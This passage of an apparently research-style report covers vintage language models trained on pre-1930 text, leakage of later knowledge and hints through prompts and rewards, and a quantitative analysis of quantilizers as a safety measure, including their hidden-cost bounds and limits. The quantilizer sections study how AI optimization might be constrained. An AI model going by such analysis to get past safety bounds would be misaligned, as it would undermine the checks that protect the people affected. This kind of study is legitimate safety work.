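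*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that a modern model is especially bad at ignoring later knowledge that bears only indirectly on a question. Asking a modern model to pretend that a discovery hasn't happened therefore cannot test whether it could make that discovery. A model that has learned general relativity has also learned that Mercury's orbit was an important clue and that many other puzzles of 1911 were not, and it could use that information without ever mentioning Einstein.

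### Three vintage models

Developers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The table lists three of these models and their scores on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. The scores come from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training corpus | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
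| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |

Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 scored no higher than that on the hard questions, and TypewriterLM scored barely higher. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scored 77.4% on the easy questions and 51.6% on the hard ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some questions mention things that didn't exist in 1913, but a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to come up with general relativity.

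The shortage of text is at least as serious as the small size of the models. *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest vintage models in September 2026, but talkie's corpus is only about 4% as long as the text used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model. GPT-1900's corpus is 0.4% as long. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes the newest vintage model, which is trained on Classical Chinese and has an 1840 cutoff.

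### GPT-1900 and the physics of 1900 to 1905

Michael Hla (mhla on Hugging Face) came closest to running Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, which he released in April 2026. He trained the model on about 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts, and finally fine-tuned it on 32,489 question-and-answer pairs.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model received an observation that contradicts 19th-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and wrote an explanation. Hla's training program rewarded good physical reasoning by making similar answers more likely. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives one version's physics score as 0.58 and refers readers to version 11 for the best-performing model.

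The 0.58 is hard to interpret because the model's card doesn't explain the scale. It is also the peak score from one training run, and the highest of many measurements tends to include some luck. Hla also trained many versions, and mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* includes a version 12 of the same contradiction training. He judged the model too small for meaningful reasoning, which fits its results on ARC.

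The 1900 cutoff is also not strict. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, mhla notes that the standard 22-billion-token model includes some text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the physics texts used for versions 6 and 11 as pre-1905.

Those five years matter because a corpus that runs to the end of 1904 could contain the accepted answer to two of the three problems that the version 6 card names, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay, and the decisive clue to the third, the photoelectric effect. Max Planck explained blackbody radiation, the glow of hot objects, in December 1900 by assuming that energy comes in packets. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity in 1902 and 1903 as one element turning into another, and they published in English. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light doesn't give more energy to the electrons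 it ejects from metal, a result that Einstein's theory of light quanta explained in 1905.

Hla has since built a separate version using only pre-1900 text. He filtered its physics texts for anachronisms and trained the model on them five times. Its model card lists "discovery RL" as the final training step but reports no score.

### Hints in the prompts and the rewards

Even with a perfect cutoff, GPT-1900 would have had help from its prompts. Hla chose the photoelectric effect because he knew it would turn out to matter, which a physicist in 1900 did not know. Suppose the physics of the time had 1,000 unexplained observations, and a discovery depends on noticing three of them together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000, so a prompt that names the right three removes the need for a search of that size. The true advantage is smaller, because other combinations might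 have led to the same theory, but it could still easily exceed the likelihood ratio of 320,000 in the earlier example of a prizewinning heading.

Rewards can also leak modern knowledge, because whoever designs a reward for good reasoning about the photoelectric effect has to know the modern explanation. If each of the 385 training steps behind version 6 had graded 64 answers as right or wrong, the grades could have carried up to 24,640 bits, roughly a page of plain text. A model needs far less than that to learn that a few familiar conclusions earn high marks.

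Training on contradictions might also teach a model to reject established theory whenever it gets a strange observation. Including some false observations would be a good control. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists confirmed it before a visitor to his laboratory showed in 1904 that it didn't exist. A model that has only learned to overturn old theories would propose new physics for both the photoelectric effect and N-rays, while one with good judgment should do so only for the photoelectric effect and suggest repeating the N-ray experiment.

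Loose marking is another danger. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained Bitcoin in terms of Zhou dynasty ritual jade, and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma. The grammar was flawless and the answers were completely wrong. A vintage physics model can similarly write that light carries energy in portions, which sounds like Einstein's theory but could mean almost anything. Einstein's paper of 1905 went further and gave the greatest energy that an ejected electron can have as

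E = hf − W

where h is Planck's constant, f is the frequency of the light and W is the energy needed to leave the metal. This predicts that the energy rises in a straight line with frequency and that light below a certain frequency ejects nothing, however bright it is. An examiner who required the equation, or at least those two predictions, would be much harder to fool.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

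The larger vintage models have had trouble with later text leaking into their training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a corpus of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The corpus ends with 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. Later text can get in when a library catalogue has the wrong date for a modern document, or when a reprint of an old book includes a new introduction or footnotes.

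Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find such documents by their anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

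Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to remove web addresses, library ownership stamps, publishers' details and editors' credits from the training text for TypewriterLM, which they released in June 2026. Rules like these remove obvious additions but wouldn't catch an entire misdated book. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that completely eliminating leakage remains difficult.

A filter that removes almost all text from after the cutoff can still leave enough to spoil a test. If one token in a thousand of a 54-billion-token corpus came from after the cutoff, that would be 54 million tokens. A filter that removed 99.99% of them would leave 5,400, enough for about 100 footnotes. If those footnotes all mentioned the same discovery, their number would be close to the 90 citations at which Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 begins to recall a paper, though they would teach a model very little if they were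 scattered over many subjects.

Leaked text probably concentrates on a few subjects, because people who add notes to old books tend to mention famous things. An editor writing a new introduction to a Victorian physics textbook is much more likely to mention Einstein than an obscure chemist of the 1920s. Talkie's known leaks also concern some of the most discussed events of the century. The overrepresentation of eminent scientists therefore makes relativity one of the worst choices for such a test. A little-known discovery would be safer, provided that examiners can still agree on whether a model has made it.

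Both groups checked their cutoffs by measuring how surprising a model finds historical events. The unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

where P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to a short description of the event. At 1.2 bits per byte, a 100-byte description has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. At 1.5 it has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, about a billion times smaller. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* and found that talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoffs of several vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat.

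These curves are good evidence that the cutoffs work for most events, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few leaks. Talkie's curve rises after 1930 even though the model knows about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues therefore added a recall test with 1,744 questions, in which a model must explain an event and give its year. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest leakage. For a test of discovery, the most useful questions would be about the discovery and the people who made it.

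Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used one Claude model to grade its answers and another as a conversation partner. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version began to write in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule, allowing answers in their training examples to use only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the".

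### Inventions after 1930

Levine and colleagues propose testing talkie on Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They report no results for any of them. Patents make good tests because an examiner can compare a model's design with a precise claim. The helicopter is a fairly easy test, though, because inventors had been building experimental ones for decades before 1930. Turing's machine was a much more original idea.

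The closest experiment they did run tested computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They gave vintage models a few example programs in Python and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, even a model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time. The vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design but improved slowly with size.

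The models' correct programs were all single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests it understood that decoding reverses encoding, an idea it must have learned from old text. This is a real but very small case of applying knowledge to something new.

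Talkie's weakness comes partly from errors in its training text. Everything from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, and ordinary transcription software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on these transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of the same amount of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer transcription systems based on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

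Such mistakes may be especially harmful in physics because a wrong exponent in an equation often looks as plausible as the right one, whereas a reader can guess a misspelled word from the words around it.

Talkie may also have learned more than its written answers show. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie ranked first overall among open models when the study compared the probabilities they assigned to right and wrong answers. It chose correctly on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34% for a model of the same design trained on web text. But when models had to write their own answers, vintage models did much worse than commercial ones. Talkie's conversational version also fell to 25% on the knowledge and inference questions, so testing only that version could easily lead to underestimating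 what talkie had learned.

Comparing probabilities could also help test models on discoveries. Talkie's successors could score two sentences about starlight, one with the deflection Einstein predicted in 1911 and one with the correct value. This would work even for sentences that a model would almost never produce, because a single calculation gives their probability. But the examiner has to write down the discovery first, and preferring the right sentence is much easier than thinking of it.

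### A model that writes like a newspaper

Hla's GPT-1964 directly illustrates how the volume of a source decides what a model writes. He trained it on books from 1900 to 1922 and American newspapers from 1900 to 1964. Quantum mechanics, nuclear fission and the structure of DNA all date from those years, but from 1923 onwards the training data contains only newspapers. The corpus could include hundreds of reports about the atomic bomb but none of the physics papers that made the bomb possible.

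On the model card for mhla's *GPT-1964*, Hla warns that the model is mostly useless because he overtrained it on newspapers and it "just outputs newspaper style text". A token-weighted prior would predict this. The card's suggested prompt begins "The luminiferous aether", the substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Those words should make a physics book a much more likely source, but apparently the model often produces newspaper text even after prompts like this.

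The corpus contains no quantum mechanics papers from 1925, so no prompt could elicit one. At best, a model could work out the physics from newspaper articles, which mostly report results and seldom explain how anyone reached them. Hla's remark is a general impression, not a measurement, and some of the problem may come from training for too long as well as from the choice of sources.

TypewriterLM's corpus has a milder form of the same imbalance. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of it. Royal Society papers, in which British scientists announced their discoveries, make up 0.13%, or 70 million tokens, while academic PDFs make up 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. The total share of science in TypewriterLM's corpus is higher than 0.13%, because the library collection also includes science books.

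### What failure and success would show

If a small vintage model fails to find general relativity, that is very weak evidence that the text of 1911 was insufficient. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could reach the theory from that text. Even if it is possible, a small model might have only a 1% chance of reaching it, so after one failure the estimate should fall from 50% to 49.7%. If the model that failed were much larger and had a 50% chance, the estimate should fall from 50% to 33%.

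A larger model would mainly make failures more informative, so the examiner would have to rule out leaks and hints to learn more from a success. If leaks and hints produce an apparent discovery 10% of the time, whether or not a real one is possible, an apparent success by the small model should raise the estimate from 50% to only 52%. If better filters and prompts reduced false successes to 0.1%, the same result would raise it to 92%.

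Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues mention other researchers who have trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with cutoffs in each year from 2000 to 2024, mostly for use in finance. Models with recent cutoffs would have far more scientific text to train on, already in digital form, and could be tested on many later discoveries. But web pages often change after their original date, so leakage of later text into the training data would remain a problem.

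Comparing models that differ only in their cutoffs would help to detect false successes. Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1946 version should do much better on general relativity than the 1913 version. If they scored about the same, the grading would probably be too lenient, or the 1913 version's corpus might contain text from after 1913.

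None of these tests would isolate the effect of weighting. If a model rediscovered relativity, the cause might be the papers of great physicists, or thousands of ordinary textbooks that explained the same physics in different ways. To tell which, a developer would have to train two models on the same old text and give great scientists more weight in one of them. There may not be enough text to do this well. If TypewriterLM's developers had repeated the Royal Society papers seven times, the upper end of the range that Ai2 considers reasonable, the papers would still have made up only 0.9% of the corpus. Reaching Olmo 3's 13.6% would have taken about 120 repetitions, and a model might then memorize the papers instead of learning to write new ones.

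## What the weighting changes for a quantilizer

No experiment has compared two models that differ only in how much weight their training text gives to great scientists. We can still calculate how such a difference would affect a quantilizer, which returns a random output from the top fraction q of its base distribution. The calculation in this section is original to this report, and its inputs are assumptions.

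### Ten million draws or ten thousand

Suppose the tail has a probability p of one in ten million under the person-weighted prior. (This generously treats everything a transformative scientist writes as transformative.) A system that samples from this prior needs 1/p draws on average, or ten million, to get one tail output. Bits make different amounts of selection easier to compare. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and

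log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23.3

so picking one output from ten million takes 23.3 bits of selection.

Now suppose a document-weighted prior makes the tail 1,000 times as likely, or one in 10,000. The system then needs only 10,000 draws on average, or 13.3 bits, because the weighting has already supplied the other ten bits.

If each draw is a 10,000-token paper and a million tokens cost $10, the average cost of one tail output falls from $1 million to $1,000. If a specialist spends an hour reviewing each paper, the average review time per tail output falls from about 5,000 working years to five.

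### Cheaper but no safer

Quantilizers are meant for scores that leave something out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. In science, a score for a new way of altering viruses might count the diseases it could cure but not the weapons it could help someone make.

Suppose the score recognizes tail outputs perfectly but misses their hidden costs. With q set equal to p, the quantilizer returns a random tail output. The probability that it returns a particular tail output a is

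Q(a) = D(a) / p

where D(a) is the probability of a under the base distribution. If the document-weighted prior makes every tail output 1,000 times as likely, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally:

Q′(a) = 1,000 D(a) / (1,000 p) = Q(a)

The weighting cuts the compute needed to sample from the tail by a factor of 1,000, but it doesn't make the selected output safer. If one tail output in 100 was a disaster before the weighting, one in 100 still is. If each disaster has a hidden harm of 100 and every other tail output has none, the selected output has an expected harm of 1 under either prior.

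The total risk could even rise. A developer who kept spending $1 million would get about 1,000 tail outputs instead of one, and about ten of them would be disasters.

This result holds only if the weighting raises the probability of all tail outputs by the same factor. If it raised disasters 2,000-fold and everything else in the tail 1,000-fold, the share of disasters in the tail would rise from 1% to about 2%. This could happen if people write more about dangerous discoveries, such as nuclear fission, than about harmless ones of equal importance. The share would fall if the most discussed work were also the most carefully checked.

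### What happens to the 1/q limit

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is about as small as p, the weighting lowers this multiplier from ten million to 10,000, which looks like a 1,000-fold improvement in safety.

But the weighting also changes the cost that the multiplier applies to. Carey calls a base distribution a *k-adequate demonstration* if its expected hidden cost is at most k. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score if they demonstrate it properly.

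Suppose tests have shown that the person-weighted base has an average hidden cost of at most 0.001. All of this cost could come from the tail, in which case tail outputs would have an average cost of 0.001/p, or 10,000. Making the tail 1,000 times as likely would then raise the average cost of the base to 1.

| | Person-weighted base, tested | Document-weighted base, not tested | Document-weighted base, tested and equally safe |
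|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the tail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average hidden cost of the base, at most | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Multiplier, 1/q | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit on expected hidden cost | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The limit improves only if someone shows that the document-weighted base is as safe as the person-weighted one. That result wouldn't make any tail output safer, but it would mean that tail outputs can't be extremely harmful, because a base with 1,000 times as many of them would be no more harmful on average.

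Heavier weighting would also make the tail easier to test. A million random outputs from the person-weighted base have only about a 10% chance of including any tail outputs, while a million from the document-weighted base would include about 100. If inspectors found no disasters among those 100, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of tail outputs are disastrous. But this test covers only harms that inspectors can recognize, and the harms of transformative science can take decades to appear.

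If an output can also have a hidden benefit of up to b, Carey's limit on the expected net hidden cost becomes

k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With b = 1, the limit of 10 in the last column rises to about 10,000, because unrecorded benefits elsewhere in the base could have offset disasters in the tail. Carey shows that if benefits and harms are both unbounded, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

### Scores that make mistakes

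Weighting can make a quantilizer safer when the score is imperfect. Suppose that under the person-weighted prior, one output in ten million is transformative work, and one in a million is a convincing fake, such as a paper with invented data, that scores just as high. Then only about 9% of high-scoring outputs are genuine. If the document-weighted prior makes transformative work 1,000 times as likely and leaves the rate of fakes unchanged, that share rises to 99%.

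If the fakes' weight also rises 1,000-fold, the figure returns to 9%. This is quite possible, since Abderhalden's large output gave his work on nonexistent enzymes as much extra weight as his real advances. Safety therefore depends on how much more weight the good outputs gain than the bad ones, which can't be inferred from a large overrepresentation factor. A weighting that favours good outputs is an exception to Jermyn's trade-off between power and danger, as is a well-chosen prompt.

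### The restatement discount

So far, the calculation has treated all the extra weight as new science. Suppose instead that 99% of the text behind the 1,000-fold figure restates existing work. The weighting then makes new work only 10 times as likely (a gain of 3.3 bits), which gives it a probability of one in a million. Finding it takes a million draws on average (19.9 bits) instead of 10,000.

A share of 99% isn't extreme. By the central estimates, about 93% of the scholarly text by or about Einstein is about him, and the imbalance is larger on the rest of the web. But the discount treats restatements as useless for producing new work, which is too pessimistic if they approach a result in different ways.

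For every new piece of work in this example, there are 99 restatements of work that was once equally good. If the score accepts a fraction r of the restatements, and all of the new work, the share of accepted outputs that are new is

1 / (1 + 99r)

If the score doesn't distinguish restatements from new work (r = 1), 1% of selections are new. For 90% to be new, the score must filter out all but about one restatement in 900.

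A restatement of relativity is easy to recognize, but even experts can miss a restatement of an obscure theorem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions. The site had listed the problems as open because Bloom didn't know about those papers. Finding them was useful but required no new mathematics.

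A proof checker wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because a proof copied from an old paper passes as easily as a new one. SiliconANGLE points out that after a computer verifies a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

Restatements can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that new work has an expected hidden harm of 1 and restatements have none, since the world has already lived with the original results. If the score accepts both, the selected outputs have an average harm of 0.01. If the score is then improved to reject restatements, the average rises to 1. Safety tests run before that change would understate the risk 100-fold.

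### Rarity and upweighting together

The number of draws depends only on the tail's original probability multiplied by the upweighting. In bits, this means subtracting the upweighting. The table gives the average number of draws needed to get one tail output, with bits in brackets.

| Person-weighted probability of the tail | No upweighting | 1.35-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
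| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 (16.6) | 74,000 (16.2) | 10,000 (13.3) | 100 (6.6) |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million (23.3) | 7.4 million (22.8) | 1 million (19.9) | 10,000 (13.3) |
| 1 in 200 million | 200 million (27.6) | 148 million (27.1) | 20 million (24.3) | 200,000 (17.6) |

The 1.35-fold column applies Ai2's extra weight for academic text and saves less than half a bit. The last row, in which only one in twenty documents by a transformative scientist belongs in the tail, takes 4.3 bits more than the middle row.

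Switching between reasonable definitions of "transformative" can shift the result by over eight bits, almost as much as a 1,000-fold upweighting. Estimates of the number of draws are therefore unlikely to be accurate even to within a factor of 100, but comparisons between two weightings of the same tail are more reliable.

### Is a quantilizer just a small optimizer?

Some critics object that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. Their argument has two halves.

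An optimizer that can output n bits chooses the best of about 2ⁿ short programs. A base distribution that generates programs by flipping a coin for each bit produces any particular n-bit program with a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ. If q is no larger than that, everything the quantilizer returns scores at least as well as the best n-bit program.

Second, in a long numbered list of random samples from the base distribution, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 1/2ⁿ, so the first such sample probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Writing down its position takes about n bits. An optimizer that can output only this position can therefore score as well as a typical output of the quantilizer.

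On this view, a quantilizer that reaches the tail is equivalent to an optimizer limited to 23.3 bits of output, or about three characters of plain text. With the document-weighted prior, the equivalent output is fewer than two characters. AI safety researchers have generally doubted that restricting a powerful system's output is enough to make it safe, so the critics conclude that quantilizing isn't enough either.

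The equivalence is loose, however. It ignores a fixed number of extra bits for describing the list and the programs, and ten extra bits would make as much difference as the 1,000-fold upweighting. It also ignores hidden costs, because it compares only scores. An optimizer that uses the same list every time always returns the same output, which could be disastrous. A quantilizer returns any given output a with probability at most D(a)/q. So does an optimizer that draws a fresh list of 1/q samples each time, since a appears in such a list with probability at most D(a)/q.

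But the critics are right that a small number of bits shouldn't reassure anyone. A tail output has the same consequences whether it takes 23.3 bits to find under one prior or 13.3 under the other. The number of bits measures how far a selected output is from the base distribution, which is evidence of safety only if the base is safe. If a corpus contained thousands of copies of a dangerous recipe, finding it would take very few bits.

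### Estimating rarity by repeated sampling

Researchers can estimate p directly for problems with checkable answers by sampling a model many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called *pass@k*, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If k attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success probability p is below about 3/k. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of failures can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

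*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On a set of programming-contest problems, coverage for Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

Those two figures also imply that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If every problem had a 0.02% chance of being solved per attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. Most problems must therefore have been far harder for the model than the average suggests, with a few easier ones providing most of the successes. An average success rate can obscure these few easier problems, just as average output obscures the few people who write most of the papers.

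Brown and colleagues fitted coverage c after k samples with the curve

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are constants for each model and task. Drawing this curve through Gemma-2B's two values and extending it to ten million samples would give a coverage of about a third. That is only a guess, because it goes 1,000 times beyond the data and the curve fitted some tasks poorly. Eight older models called Pythia solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training text contained less code, which would mean that the mixture of sources put these solutions out of practical reach.

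In the same experiments, the benefit of drawing more samples depended heavily on the score used to choose among them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of mathematics problems in 100 samples, and to 98.4% in 10,000. Without a way to check answers, the best selection method raised the share of correct final answers only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. This problem would be worse for a quantilizer for science, because there is no known correct answer to check a new theory against.

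### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is another kind of upweighting, because it makes a model's successful attempts more likely. Researchers have therefore asked whether it adds new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to sample.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the base version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts.

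Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises its chance on the first to 50% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 25%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model always solves the first but can't solve the second.

Wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer, though, and a model that makes many attempts has many chances to guess it. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest used in several of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore required the reasoning to be correct as well. By that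 measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models solved. In one set of 25 problems, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24. They got similar results in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but mostly relied on another language model to judge the reasoning.

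Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task and on any help the model gets. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Given 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 251 of 300 problems and the base model solved 243. All of the net gain came from questions that required searching. Both versions solved 84 of the 100 mathematics problems, but the training included no mathematics, so this result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning on mathematics could do.

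*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score from two attempts exceeded the base model's best from 16. One attempt matched eight from the base model, a gain of about three bits. But 16 attempts are too few to show whether the base model would eventually have caught up, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' tests.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with very hard problems. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

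advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In groups of eight, a solution with a probability of one in ten million appears in only one group in 1.25 million. If its probability were 1,000 times higher, it would appear in one group in 1,250.

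The weighting of the training text may therefore matter more for reinforcement learning than for a quantilizer. A training run that never finds a success can't start to improve, whereas a quantilizer can keep sampling until a rare success appears, though this has a drawback. After the restatement discount, new work would appear in only one group in 125,000.

Cai and colleagues got around this problem by having a stronger model write solutions to about 20 selected problems in each of three rounds. Averaged over five models, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Qu similarly found that small models that had mastered every step of a task could still fail to learn the whole task, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. For transformative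 science, such examples would have to come from someone who could already do such work.

If reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model could already produce, the D(a)/q limit still applies in principle, but the multiplier can be huge. Raising an output's probability from one in ten million to one in three multiplies it by about 3.3 million. If training creates outputs that the base model would never produce, D(a) is zero for those outputs. Carey, following Taylor, shows that a strategy using them has no limit on the hidden harm it can do. Stronger evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is therefore a reason to rely less on a safety guarantee based on the original model.

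### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a test that rules out copying a complete published solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his website in August. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

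Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It worked without human help and had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because the attempt cost $405 once they applied the model's actual prices.

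That third conjecture was the first on Bloom's list and dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two have this property. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, each total from 0 to 15 comes from exactly one subset. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that, for any fixed fraction, the largest number can be below that fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

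Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Solving these five problems took more than $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. That is about three attempts per problem, too few to show that the model can't solve a given one. Even if it could solve a problem half the time, it would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

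The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including many from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. This total covers solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it isn't comparable with the success rate of two in 68. Outsiders know how many problems AI systems have solved but not how many they have tried, a complaint Adamczewski and Bloom make about earlier announcements.

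Using open problems rules out the most obvious kind of restatement, but a solution may still need only a small change to known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and had straightforward solutions. Bloom chose these 68 problems partly to avoid that. He thinks solutions will probably contain important new ideas, although mathematicians will need time to judge them. On a first look, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of problem 126.

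### Why the Erdős results don't measure a human-like prior

GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but that doesn't make its solution common in a distribution of human mathematics. Nobody had published a solution in the decades since Erdős and two colleagues posed the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however rare they are in human writing, so a model trained this way can often solve a problem that almost no human author would. Its success rate reflects both the training text and the later training, and their effects are hard to separate.

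An attempt is also much more than one draw from a distribution of papers. GPT-6 Astra could run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and revise its proof for hours. At the token price assumed earlier, $300 buys as much text as 3,000 paper-length draws. But requiring a formal proof makes the test harder. Epoch AI notes that an 18-page AI solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail the test.

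The test also starts after an important part of the work is done, because Erdős, one of the most prolific and influential mathematicians of the century, had already chosen the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often harder. The tail in this section's calculation includes both abilities.

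Sampling at a temperature of 1 from a model trained only to predict text would give a better estimate, though still an imperfect one, because modern training text already includes a lot of material that other models wrote. Showing with 95% confidence that tail outputs are no more common than one in ten million would also take about 30 million samples in a row without a tail output. Those samples would cost $3 million at the same token price, and specialists would have to check every one.
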